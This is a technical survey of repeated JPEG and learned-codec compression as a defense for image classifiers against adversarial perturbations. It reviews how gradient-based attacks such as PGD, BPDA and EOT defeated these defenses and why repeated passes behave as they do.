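# Repeated image compression as a defense against adversarial attacks

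## Adversarial images, lossy compression and the idea of repeating it

Repeated image compression is a proposed defense for image classifiers, the neural networks that assign a label such as "washer" or "hamster" to a picture. An attacker with access to a classifier can make it mislabel a picture by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. To counter this, the defender compresses the picture with a lossy method such as JPEG, which discards fine detail, then decompresses it, and repeats this cycle several times before giving the result to the classifier. Each cycle is called a pass, and the method used to compress and decompress the picture is called a codec.

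Researchers tested single JPEG passes from 2016 on, and repeated passes in 2022 and April 2025. Räber, Aczel and colleagues then reported in *Keep It Real* (2025) that an attack computed through one JPEG pass lowers the accuracy of a repeated JPEG defense to about that of a single pass.

### How an attacker computes the change

Write $x$ for a picture, $y$ for its correct label and $f$ for the classifier. An adversarial image is a picture $x'$ with $f(x') \neq y$ that stays close to the original:

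$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The left side is the largest change in any pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A color pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8, so a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the attacker may change all 150,528 values.

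Much of the attack's strength comes from that number. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a classifier that simply multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change per input stays tiny while the change in the total grows with the size of the picture. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and turned it into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

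$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. Its gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. FGSM uses only that direction, ignores the gradient's size, and changes each pixel value by the full budget in one step.

The weakness of a single step is that the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps, recomputed the gradient after each, and clipped any pixel value that had left the budget. This is iterated FGSM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the same procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD) and started it from random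 points within the budget:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t, y))\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which for this kind of budget clips any value outside its permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. A typical setting is ten steps, each a quarter of the budget. With a budget of 8/255, each step moves a value by 2/255, so ten steps in the same direction would move it by 20/255, but the projection limits the total change to 8/255.

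Iterated FGSM and PGD can be much stronger attacks than FGSM. Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, attacked ResNet50, a widely used classifier, on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection. With no defense and a budget of 8/255, the classifier labeled 93% of the pictures correctly under FGSM but only about 4% under iterated FGSM or PGD. PGD has become the standard benchmark attack for defenses, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

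### One JPEG pass

CCITT's *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-tone Still images* (1992) set out JPEG as a standard. A JPEG encoder commonly starts by converting red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two color-difference channels, and many encoders then store the two color channels at reduced resolution. The encoder divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values. A discrete cosine transform converts the 64 values of a block into 64 coefficients, each measuring how much of one fixed wave pattern the block contains. The first coefficient represents the block's average, and the rest represent increasingly fine wave patterns. The transform itself loses nothing, since its inverse would return the same block.

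The main loss comes from rounding. The encoder divides each coefficient by an entry in a quantization table and rounds to a whole number. The decoder multiplies back. In the notation of Ahumada and Watson, with $I$ for the coefficient and $Q$ for the table entry,

$$S = \mathrm{round}(I/Q), \qquad I_{\text{restored}} = S \cdot Q$$

Under the standard, the user chooses the table entries. Between these two steps the encoder also packs the whole numbers $S$ into a compact file. This packing is lossless, and a defender can skip it because the classifier receives only the decoded picture. The decoder then inverts the cosine transform, joins the blocks and converts the colors back to red, green and blue.

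A JPEG pass erases some parts of a perturbation and enlarges others, depending on how close each coefficient lay to a rounding boundary. For example, if a coefficient is 37 and its quantization table entry is 16, the quotient is 2.31, so the encoder stores 2 and the decoder returns 32. If an attacker pushes the coefficient to 39, the quotient is 2.44 and the encoder still stores 2, which erases the change. But if the attacker pushes it to 41, the quotient is 2.56, so the encoder stores 3 and the decoder returns 48, turning a change of 4 into a change of 16.

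How the attacker spreads the budget also matters. Suppose every value in one channel moves by 8. The transform preserves the total energy of the change, so the 64 coefficients of a block move by a root mean square of 8, which is half a quantization step of 16. If the signs of the change alternate irregularly, the energy spreads over many coefficients and rounding can remove much of it. But if all 64 values move in the same direction, the energy collects in a single coefficient, which moves by 64, or exactly four steps, and the change survives rounding. An attacker who expects JPEG compression therefore has a reason to prefer changes that all go in the same direction.

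The quality factor sets the size of the table entries. Larger entries mean coarser rounding, as the textbook chapter *JPEG Still-Image Compression Standard* explains. The factor runs up to 100, and lower values compress the image more. On 100 ImageNet pictures, Räber and colleagues measured 3.80 bits per pixel at quality 95, 1.65 at quality 75, 0.78 at quality 25 and 0.35 at quality 5. They regard values above 70 as high quality and values below 30 as low quality, where pictures may look blurry and pixelated. Choosing a value is difficult for a defender because coarser rounding removes larger perturbations but also more of the picture.

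### Learned codecs

A learned codec replaces the fixed transform with trained neural networks. An encoder network turns the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent code. The codec rounds these numbers, which again discards information, and a decoder network builds a picture from the rounded code. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the number of bits the code would need and the distance between output and original. Some codecs add a term that rewards outputs for resembling natural pictures. At the settings that Räber and colleagues used for most of their tests, the learned codecs HiFiC and ELIC used 0.15 and 0.14 bits per pixel, less than a fifth of what JPEG used at quality 25.

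### Several passes in front of a classifier

With $g$ for one pass through a codec, the defended system computes

$$f(g(g(\dots g(x))))$$

Repeated compression is a form of purification, in which the defender processes the input to remove adversarial changes without changing the classifier. Codec designers aim to preserve what people look at, so a washer should still look like a washer after every pass. The perturbation is a faint pattern that the attacker fitted to the exact pixel values, and codecs aren't designed to preserve it. If one pass removes part of it, further passes might remove most of the rest.

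Early experiments showed that ordinary image operations can undo many adversarial attacks. Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/255, then measured how many of the successful attacks stopped working after each operation. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks by FGSM and its plain iterated form. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterated attacks, but never all of them. FGSM's perturbations survived more often because they are cruder, while the finer adjustments of the iterated attacks are easier to disturb. None of the attacks took the operations into account, so the results are only limited evidence of how well these operations would work against an attacker who planned for them.

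The step from one pass to several needs an argument of its own. After one JPEG pass the coefficients already sit on multiples of their table entries, and a second identical pass would at first sight find nothing left to round. (A codec for which this holds exactly is idempotent.)

The approach had practical advantages over the main alternative, adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on adversarial images. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training needs considerably larger networks, and their best model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, reached 46% accuracy against their strongest attack. A codec needs no retraining and fits in front of any classifier, including one that somebody else trained. It is also fast. On a single RTX 3090 graphics card, Räber and colleagues needed 5 milliseconds to classify a picture with no defense, 8 with a JPEG pass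 and 14 with a pass through HiFiC or ELIC. Five passes raised this to 33 milliseconds for HiFiC and 36 for ELIC. Purification with diffusion models, image generators that work by removing noise in many small steps, takes far longer. *Keep It Real*, by Räber and colleagues, reports over 60 minutes for 100 pictures with one such method, against 1.5 seconds with a learned codec.

### What the accuracy figures measure

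Clean accuracy is the share of pictures a defended classifier labels correctly when nobody attacks, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack. A codec usually lowers clean accuracy. In *Keep It Real*, ResNet50 labeled 80.64% of ImageNet pictures correctly without a defense and 71.54% after one JPEG pass.

Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker knew about the defense. A defense-unaware attack uses only the classifier's gradients, while a defense-aware attack also accounts for the codec, most directly by computing gradients through both. On Imagenette, with one JPEG pass at quality 25 before ResNet50 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy under iterated FGSM was 98% when the attack ignored JPEG and 21% when it computed gradients through JPEG.

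Security researchers, including Kurakin and colleagues, commonly use "black-box" for an attacker who has no access to the model. Readers who assume that meaning will misjudge what the experiments tested in both 2025 papers by Räber and colleagues. The "black-box" attacker in those papers has the classifier's gradients and only leaves out the compression, so the term means defense-unaware. Their "white-box" attacker is defense-aware and also computes gradients through the codec. *Keep It Real* adds a "gray-box" attacker, also defense-aware, who can run the codec but cannot compute gradients through it.

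Even a defense-aware attack gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which is the share of pictures for which no adversarial image exists within the budget. A picture wrongly counts as robust when the attack misses its adversarial images. For example, FGSM put the undefended ResNet50 at 93%, but an attack with ten smaller steps within the same budget showed that the true figure was at most about 4%. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that more searching of the same kind would gain little. They conceded that isolated images with much higher losses might still exist. Their networks also had no codec in front of them, and PGD may work badly when its gradients must pass through a chain of rounding steps.

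When that happens, the defense looks strong because it spoils the attacker's gradients, even though adversarial images within the budget still exist. This is called gradient masking. Rounding is an obvious cause. In the example above, changing the coefficient from 37 to 37.1 leaves the decoded value at 32, so the gradient through that step is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attacker could still make the harmful change to 41. To get useful gradients, attackers can replace the rounding with a smooth function when computing them, as differentiable versions of JPEG and the more general backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) do.

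Running an existing attack with a larger budget $\varepsilon$ is one way to check for masking. A larger budget only adds images for the attacker to choose from, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as $\varepsilon$ grows. In *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues use this reasoning when they treat a codec that stays accurate at large budgets as suspect. At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the washer with a photograph of a hamster, so any remaining accuracy means the attack has failed.

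## 2016 to 2018: one JPEG pass as a defense, and how it was broken

The case for JPEG as a defense began with the observation that virtually all the photo collections used to train classifiers consist of JPEG files, so a classifier learns only from pictures that JPEG can produce. An adversarial perturbation will almost certainly turn a picture into one that JPEG cannot produce. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) reasoned that compressing the picture again might reverse this change.

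They tried this on OverFeat, an early ImageNet classifier, with one-step FGSM as the attack and JPEG at quality 75. OverFeat labeled 58% of the clean validation pictures correctly. FGSM lowered this to 23% at a perturbation size of 1/255, 11% at 5/255 and 9% at 10/255, and the JPEG pass raised these figures to 48%, 26% and 17%. JPEG recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy at the smallest size and about a sixth at the largest, though even the largest perturbations were barely visible. They called JPEG "far from a solution."

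They also wrote that they did not yet understand why it worked on small perturbations. Rounding explains part of it. The usual brightness table for quality 75 has step sizes from about 5 to 60, so a perturbation budget of 1/255 pushes few coefficients across a rounding boundary, while a budget of 10/255 can move them by two full steps where the steps are smallest.

Dziugaite and colleagues ran a control experiment that ruled out the possibility that any noise of similar strength would disrupt the perturbation. They took the change that JPEG made to each adversarial picture, shuffled it randomly across the pixels, and added it to the picture. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, accuracy fell from 23% without treatment to 7%. In all these tests, the attacker knew OverFeat's weights but did not account for JPEG.

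Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, varied the quality factor. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and a German traffic-sign dataset, then attacked them with FGSM and with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that flips the label. As they lowered the quality from 100, fewer attacks succeeded at first, but more succeeded again at low qualities, perhaps because JPEG's own artifacts caused errors. They therefore retrained the CIFAR-10 network on compressed pictures, at nine qualities from 100 down to 20, and called this "vaccination." It helped most at low qualities. Their attacker had full access to the original network but did not account for the compression or the retraining.

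Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) made a broader comparison in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. They tested five ways of transforming images before ResNet50 classified them: JPEG at quality 75, cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of color levels, and two more elaborate methods, total variance minimization and image quilting. Total variance minimization keeps a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the smoothest picture that fits them. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs.

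Guo and colleagues never let the attacker know about the transformation, but they varied which network the attacker could see. When they retrained ResNet50 on transformed pictures and tested it with attacks computed on the original network, all the transformations used in retraining became much more effective. When the attacker could compute new attacks on the retrained network, JPEG and color reduction were weak defenses, while networks with the other three transformations still labeled up to half of the pictures correctly. Much of JPEG's apparent strength had come from testing it against attacks computed on a different network. Räber and colleagues later credited this study with arguing that JPEG is a very effective defense, but Guo and colleagues concluded that a strong transformation should be both non-differentiable and random, and JPEG is non-differentiable but not random.

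### SHIELD

SHIELD, the defense in *Shield* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018), compresses each block of 8 by 8 pixels at a quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, so neighboring blocks can lose different amounts of detail. Four versions of ResNet50, each retrained on pictures compressed at one of these qualities, then vote on the label. The test covered all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The attacker had the weights of the original ResNet50 but not of the retrained versions, and didn't know about the compression.

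| Accuracy (%) | No attack | FGSM, ε = 4 | Iterated FGSM, ε = 4 | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 75.6 | 18.4 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0 | 44.0 | 52.5 | 74.4 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7 | 55.8 | 62.4 | 67.3 |
| SHIELD | 72.1 | 59.3 | 65.6 | 71.9 |

Under the two FGSM attacks, SHIELD gained only 3 to 4 points over plain JPEG at quality 20, but it lost less accuracy on clean pictures. The test conditions also favored SHIELD, because the attacker had access to the exact network used in the plain JPEG tests but not to the four networks SHIELD used.

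The paper's most impressive claim, that the defenses eliminate up to 98% of attacks, comes from its results against DeepFool. DeepFool stops as soon as the label flips, so the picture ends up just across the classifier's decision boundary. Almost any disturbance can push it back, and even JPEG at quality 100 did so. An attacker who expects some disturbance can push the picture further across the boundary.

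Two ways of attacking through JPEG were public when SHIELD appeared, and Das and colleagues discussed both. They objected that the first had only preliminary results on 1,000 pictures and might fail against random JPEG quality settings. They described the second but did not test it.

### Letting gradients through the rounding step

Most of JPEG poses no difficulty for an attacker who wants gradients. The color conversion and the cosine transform multiply the pixel values by fixed numbers and add them up, and the reduction of the color channels averages squares of four values. Only the rounding blocks the gradient. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, replaced it. With $u = I/Q$ for a coefficient divided by its table entry, and $\lfloor u \rceil$ for $u$ rounded to the nearest whole number, their substitute is

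$$\lfloor u \rceil + (u - \lfloor u \rceil)^3$$

The cubic term is at most 1/8, so the result stays close to true rounding. Its derivative is $3(u - \lfloor u \rceil)^2$, which is zero only when $u$ is a whole number.

For the earlier coefficient of 37, with a table entry of 16, true rounding gives 2 and the substitute gives 2.03 with a slope of 0.29. At a coefficient of 39, closer to the boundary at 40, the slope is 0.57. The attacker can now use the gradient to tell which way the decoded value will eventually move, and the gradient is strongest for the coefficients closest to a boundary.

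The attack places this differentiable JPEG in front of the classifier and runs FGSM or iterated FGSM through both. Shin and Song tested the resulting pictures against an ordinary JPEG codec, with its real rounding, using ResNet50 and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table shows accuracy under ten steps of iterated FGSM with a budget of 3/255. Each column is a defense and each row an attack.

| Accuracy (%) | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
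|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| Attack ignores JPEG | 0.2 | 9.5 | 30.4 | 44.2 |
| Attack through quality 50 | 23.3 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 45.9 |
| Attack through all four settings | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 |

An attacker who knew that the defender used JPEG quality 50 reduced accuracy from 64.7% to 0.6%, while an attack that ignored JPEG reduced it only to 30.4%. But against quality 25, the attack designed for quality 50 did no better than the one that ignored JPEG, and against the undefended network it did much worse.

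For a defender whose quality factor is unknown, Shin and Song computed the loss $L_i$ under each of four settings (no JPEG and qualities 75, 50 and 25) and combined the four gradients with the weights

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{e^{L_i}}{\sum_j e^{L_j}}$$

A setting under which the classifier still gives the right answer has a low loss and so receives a large weight. Each step therefore concentrates on the settings that the attack hasn't yet defeated. This makes the attack somewhat weaker against any single setting. At quality 50, for example, it leaves the classifier with 4.6% accuracy instead of 0.6%. The experiment always included the defender's actual quality among the four, so it doesn't show how well the attack would work against a quality the attacker had left out.

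The same method also worked for the harder goal of forcing one particular wrong label. With a perturbation budget of 7/255 and a JPEG defense at quality 25, the combined attack produced the target label on 69.1% of the pictures, compared with 0.1% for the attack that ignored JPEG.

Attacks other than iterated FGSM can also specialize to one quality. In *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos later ran Carlini and Wagner's attack through a differentiable JPEG at one fixed quality. It succeeded on 66% of pictures at quality 80, but only 13% at quality 70 and 12% at quality 90. Their method for covering several qualities brought all three success rates to between 64% and 66%, with perturbations nearly twice as large on average.

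### Running the real codec forward and a substitute backward

Shin and Song had to write a differentiable version of every step in JPEG. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that an attacker can skip this work. Their method, BPDA, uses the real codec to compute the classifier's output and a smooth substitute only to compute the gradient. The simplest substitute is the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. This is the "straight-through" version, and one step of it goes as follows:

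1. Run the current adversarial picture $x'$ through the real codec to get $z = g(x')$.
2. Give $z$ to the classifier and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$.
3. Treat this gradient as if it were the gradient with respect to $x'$.
4. Take one PGD step in that direction and start again.

In the notation used so far,

$$\nabla_{x'} J(g(x'), y) \approx \nabla_z J(z, y)\big|_{z = g(x')}$$

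The approximation suits a codec because a codec's output resembles its input. Since $g(x) \approx x$, the attacker can approximate the derivative of $g$ by that of the identity, which is 1. The true derivative of rounding is zero at nearly every point, but it describes only infinitely small changes, and the attacker makes larger ones. With a table entry of 16, raising a coefficient from 37 to 53 raises the decoded value from 32 to 48. The output rises as much as the input over a whole quantization step, so the average slope is 1.

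Each step is therefore somewhat inaccurate, and BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Athalye and colleagues found that the errors matter less over many steps. They also found that the forward pass should keep the real defense. When they used the substitute in both directions, the attack failed completely against one defense they studied and was many times weaker against another. Shin and Song did use their substitute in both directions, which worked because the substitute imitates JPEG so closely.

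An attacker can use the straight-through version without knowing how the codec works, as long as they can run it. This applies equally to learned codecs. When the identity function is too crude an approximation, BPDA allows the attacker to use any differentiable function that imitates the defense. Räber and colleagues later trained a U-Net, a type of image-processing network, for this purpose.

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, including the five transformations of Guo and colleagues. They used straight-through BPDA against JPEG and color reduction, and reported that each of the five can be bypassed on its own. They gave a figure only for the strongest of the five, and not for JPEG, which Guo and colleagues had ranked among the weaker ones. The strongest had kept accuracy above 60% in the original kind of test.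 Under the new attack, accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered, and the classifier assigned every picture to a wrong class that the attackers had picked at random.

*Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) later measured this directly and reports that 50 rounds of BPDA pushed accuracy below 5% for both JPEG and SHIELD. Its authors had an interest in seeing these defenses fail because they were proposing rival ones, but the result agrees with the others. Some of the rival defenses withstood plain BPDA because they changed the picture so much, and so randomly, that the assumption $g(x) \approx x$ no longer held.

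### Averaging over random settings

Randomness causes a different problem for the attacker. SHIELD divides a 299 by 299 pixel image into about 1,400 blocks and randomly picks one of four qualities for each. A gradient computed for one random draw is partly specific to that draw, and the defender will draw again. Shin and Song's table shows how badly an attack can fail when it is fitted to the wrong quality.

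The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye had introduced with other colleagues in 2017. The attacker no longer tries to raise the loss for one draw but raises the average loss over all draws. If $t$ stands for the defense with one particular random draw, and $T$ for the distribution of draws, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[J(t(x), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla_x J(t(x), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x J(t_i(x), y)$$

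At each step the attacker runs the defense $k$ times with fresh random draws, computes a gradient for each, and averages the gradients. Averaging tends to cancel components that help only under a particular draw, leaving those that help under most draws. The accuracy of the average depends on how much the gradients differ and how many the attacker samples, and hardly at all on the enormous number of possible draws. For one randomized defense, Athalye and colleagues found that ten samples per step were enough. When the defense is also non-differentiable, as with random JPEG, the attacker can compute each gradient using BPDA or a differentiable version of JPEG.

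A defender can't easily stop EOT by adding more randomness. To keep its clean accuracy, a defense has to label the same picture correctly under nearly every random draw, so the pictures it passes to the classifier must remain similar in what matters for the label. That similarity also lets one perturbation work across many draws. Athalye and colleagues demonstrated this on a defense that randomly resizes and pads each picture. Its inventors had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Their own strongest attack had left the defense with 32.8% accuracy, and EOT reduced that to 0%.

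A year later, a team that included several of SHIELD's inventors attacked it in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019). Their attack used Shin's differentiable JPEG and averaged the classifier's outputs over the four qualities and the four networks. It compressed the whole picture at each quality and did not simulate the random mixture of blocks. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 16/255, the attack reduced accuracy from 63.3% to 1.7%. It targeted the label that the defended system ranked least likely, and the system chose that label for 64.3% of the pictures.

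That budget is four times the one in the table of SHIELD's results, so the larger perturbation could explain part of the drop. But when Cornelius and colleagues ran an attack at the same budget that ignored JPEG and used a network outside SHIELD's four, accuracy was 38.1%. When the attacker knew about JPEG but couldn't see SHIELD's weights and had to train substitute networks, accuracy was 21.4%. So keeping the weights secret protected SHIELD more than its random compression did.

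The work also revealed an error in the original evaluation. Cornelius noticed that his adversarial images failed against the published SHIELD code but succeeded against another implementation with the same settings. The published code cropped every image to its center before classifying it, a step meant only for training, and the original attacks had not taken this into account. According to the 2019 paper, the cropping accounted for a significant part of the robustness first reported for SHIELD.

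### One pass, or many

Stronger attacks have since removed most of the protection from a single JPEG pass. In *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues tested several defense-aware attacks against one pass. Under the most effective attack, ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet was 5.19% at a budget of 4/255 and 0.24% at 8/255. ViT, a classifier with a different architecture, scored 0.88% and 0.04%.

Defenders could still change the codec or repeat the pass. A 2022 defense changed the codec by putting restoration networks between random JPEG passes. Repetition had some appeal because the attacks described here all relied on a substitute for a single pass. If each substitute is slightly wrong, the errors might accumulate over ten or fifty passes. The final picture might also differ enough from the input to make the identity function a poor substitute for the whole sequence.

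But Athalye and colleagues had already listed repeatedly feeding a computation's output back in as input among the common causes of useless gradients, because the gradient may shrink toward zero or grow without limit on its way back through the chain. One defense of this kind, PixelDefend, rebuilds a picture with an image generator in a long series of steps. Its inventors had reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and considered an attack through the whole series impractical. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to bypass the series and reduced accuracy to 9%. None of these studies tested whether extra JPEG passes remove perturbations that survive the first one or only make the gradient harder to compute.

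## What later passes do to the image and to the attacker's gradient

Arithmetic on a single coefficient explains much of what later JPEG passes do at a fixed quality. If a coefficient is 37 and its table entry is 10, the quotient is 3.7, so the encoder stores 4 and the decoder returns 40. If an attacker moves the coefficient to 39 before the first pass, the quotient is 3.9 and the decoder still returns 40, so the change disappears. If the attacker moves it to 34 instead, the quotient is 3.4, so the encoder stores 3 and the decoder returns 30.

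The second pass starts from 40 or 30. Dividing by 10 gives exactly 4 or 3, so rounding does not change the result.

| Coefficient before the first pass | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (clean) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 39 (attacked) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 34 (attacked) | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The same argument covers a whole picture, provided that each encoder receives exactly what the previous decoder computed. Write $C$ for the cosine transform and $R$ for the step that divides by the table entries, rounds and multiplies back. One pass is $g(x) = C^{-1}RCx$, and two passes give

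$$g(g(x)) = C^{-1}R\,C\,C^{-1}R\,Cx = C^{-1}RR\,Cx = C^{-1}R\,Cx = g(x)$$

The inner $C$ and $C^{-1}$ cancel, and rounding a whole number leaves it unchanged, so $g(g(x)) = g(x)$. A codec with this property is idempotent. Ideal JPEG at one quality therefore changes the image only in the first pass, and later passes can't remove any perturbation that remains. In the example, the attacker's change of 3 has become a difference of 10, and further passes will not reduce it.

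### Why real JPEG doesn't settle at once

Real decoders round pixel values to whole numbers and clip them to the range from 0 to 255. This moves the coefficients slightly off their multiples before the next pass.

Rounding the pixels matters little at low quality. It changes each value by at most 0.5, so no coefficient in a block of 64 values can move by more than 4. A coefficient that sits on a multiple of its table entry has to move by at least half that entry to round to a different multiple. One rounding of the pixels therefore can't shift a coefficient to a different multiple if its entry is above 8, and at quality 50 or below every entry in the usual brightness table is at least 10. At quality 95, several entries are 1. Rounding typically moves a coefficient by about 0.29, so if the errors behave like independent noise, roughly one in twelve of the coefficients with an entry of 1 will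 change on the next pass.

Color conversion doesn't increase the basic error, because brightness is a weighted average of red, green and blue. But software may also round the brightness and color channels, and these errors add up.

Clipping can do more because it pushes pixels in one direction. Suppose JPEG at quality 50 decodes a nearly white block, and half of its 64 pixels come out 3 above the maximum of 255. Clipping lowers those 32 pixels by 3 each. The first coefficient is the sum of the 64 values divided by 8, so it falls by 12. Its table entry is 16, so a fall of 12 is enough for the second pass to store the next lower number, which darkens the whole block by 2. The same pixels now exceed the maximum by only 1, clipping lowers the coefficient by 4, and the third pass leaves it where it is. (This ignores the other 63 coefficients, which clipping also disturbs.)

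The reduced resolution of the color channels can also change the image on later passes. Many decoders interpolate between neighboring color values to avoid visible squares, so the next encoder may not get the same values back when it averages the pixels. Along one row, with a weight of three quarters on the nearer value and one quarter on the next, a color value of 100 between two zeros comes back as 75. Rounding the coefficients then reverses the smaller changes and makes the larger ones permanent. A decoder that copies each stored color value into four pixels avoids these changes, because the average of the four is the original value.

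There are finitely many pictures with whole-number pixels, and each pass is deterministic, so repeated passes must eventually return to an earlier picture. Judging from the arithmetic, most blocks at low quality probably settle on the first pass or soon after. In *Improving Multi-generation Robustness of Learned Image Compression*, Li, Yang and Wang (2022) call JPEG's loss over repeated compression trivial and attribute this to its exactly invertible transform. They also cite work from 2000 that found that rounding and clipping pixels had little effect on JPEG.

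A defender can restart the rounding by changing the quality between passes, which may remove a surviving perturbation or enlarge it. Suppose the first pass used a table entry of 10 and left the clean coefficient at 40 and the attacked one at 30. If the second pass uses an entry of 30, both coefficients become 30 and the perturbation disappears. If it uses an entry of 22, the clean coefficient becomes 44 and the attacked one 22, so the gap grows from 10 to 22.

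Moving the block grid also restarts the rounding. If the defender crops three pixels from the left edge, each new block contains pixels from two old ones, and its coefficients are no longer multiples of the rounding step. The main repeated-JPEG experiments included neither change. Räber and colleagues repeated JPEG at one quality and used the codec in Kornia, an open-source image-processing library. Kornia's documentation page *Codec* states that the codec pads pictures only at the bottom and right and then crops them back to size, so the grid stays in place.

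### Learned codecs keep changing the picture

Most learned codecs aren't idempotent. According to Li and colleagues, *Instability of Successive Deep Image Compression* (Kim, Jang, Choi and Lee, 2020) was the first study of the problem. Kim's team tested leading codecs and found serious quality loss in most of them. They then trained with a penalty for any difference between the rounded latent codes of the first and second passes. Li and colleagues say this slowed the loss but didn't stop it. The survey *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) still lists drift over repeated passes among the practical problems of learned codecs.

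These studies measure image quality as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels (dB), where higher is better. A loss of 10 dB means the mean squared difference from the original image has grown tenfold. *Lossy Image Compression with Normalizing Flows* (2020) reports that the output of a learned codec from 2018 lost almost 1 dB after one more compression pass and up to 10 dB after 15 more.

Haim and Shocher (*Your Codec, Your Generator*, 2026) measured newer codecs over 50 passes and stored the image with whole-number pixel values after each pass. ELIC is one of the codecs that Räber and colleagues used as a defense.

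| Codec | Test pictures | Bits per pixel | PSNR after 1 pass (dB) | PSNR after 50 passes (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIC | 1,000 faces | 0.37 | 34.87 | 31.10 |
| ELIC with the decoder of Xu and others | the same faces | 0.37 | 32.72 | 24.88 |
| HPCM | 24 photographs | 0.38 | 33.99 | 28.12 |
| AEIC | 24 photographs | 0.04 | 23.30 | 13.32 |

HPCM's typical error grows from about 5 to about 10 pixel values, which is more than the maximum change of 8 that a perturbation budget of 8/255 allows. AEIC's grows from about 17 to about 55.

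The loss slows as the number of passes grows. In another test, at 0.71 bits per pixel, HPCM fell from 37.16 dB to 32.75 dB after 32 passes, but only to 32.20 dB after 50. Haim and Shocher kept fractional pixel values in that test, so rounding the pixels can't be the cause of the loss. They were promoting their own remedy and had a reason to show the problem at its worst, but the earlier studies found the same pattern in other codecs.

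Li and colleagues traced much of the drift to the way learned codecs round. A JPEG table entry stays the same from pass to pass. Many learned codecs predict a mean $\mu$ for each number $y$ in the latent code, subtract it before rounding and add it back afterwards:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{round}(y - \mu) + \mu$$

The prediction depends on other parts of the latent code, so a small disturbance anywhere can shift the values that $y$ can be rounded to. If $y$ is 3.7 and the codec predicts a mean of 0.1, the result is 4.1. If the next two passes predict means of 0.3 and 0.5, the value becomes 4.3 and then 4.5. Plain rounding would give 4 each time. Li and colleagues switched trained networks to plain rounding, changing nothing else. Quality after the first pass stayed about the same, and much less quality was lost over 50 passes.

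The networks themselves cause some drift, because training usually covers only one pass and doesn't require the decoder to reverse the encoder exactly. Li and colleagues tried two remedies on top of plain rounding: a training term that rewards reversibility, and a latent code with more channels. With either one, the average quality loss after 50 passes stayed below 1 dB.

Making the networks exactly invertible isn't enough, because the pixels still have to become whole numbers between passes. Haim and Shocher tested a 2023 codec trained to be idempotent. It kept its picture unchanged through 50 passes when pixel values could be fractional, but lost 20.91 dB with whole-number pixels, which it wasn't designed for. The decoder of Xu and others (2024) in the table also aims at idempotence. It guides an image generator toward a picture that would compress to the same code again, but the match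 is only approximate. It lost 7.84 dB, about twice as much as ELIC with its ordinary decoder.

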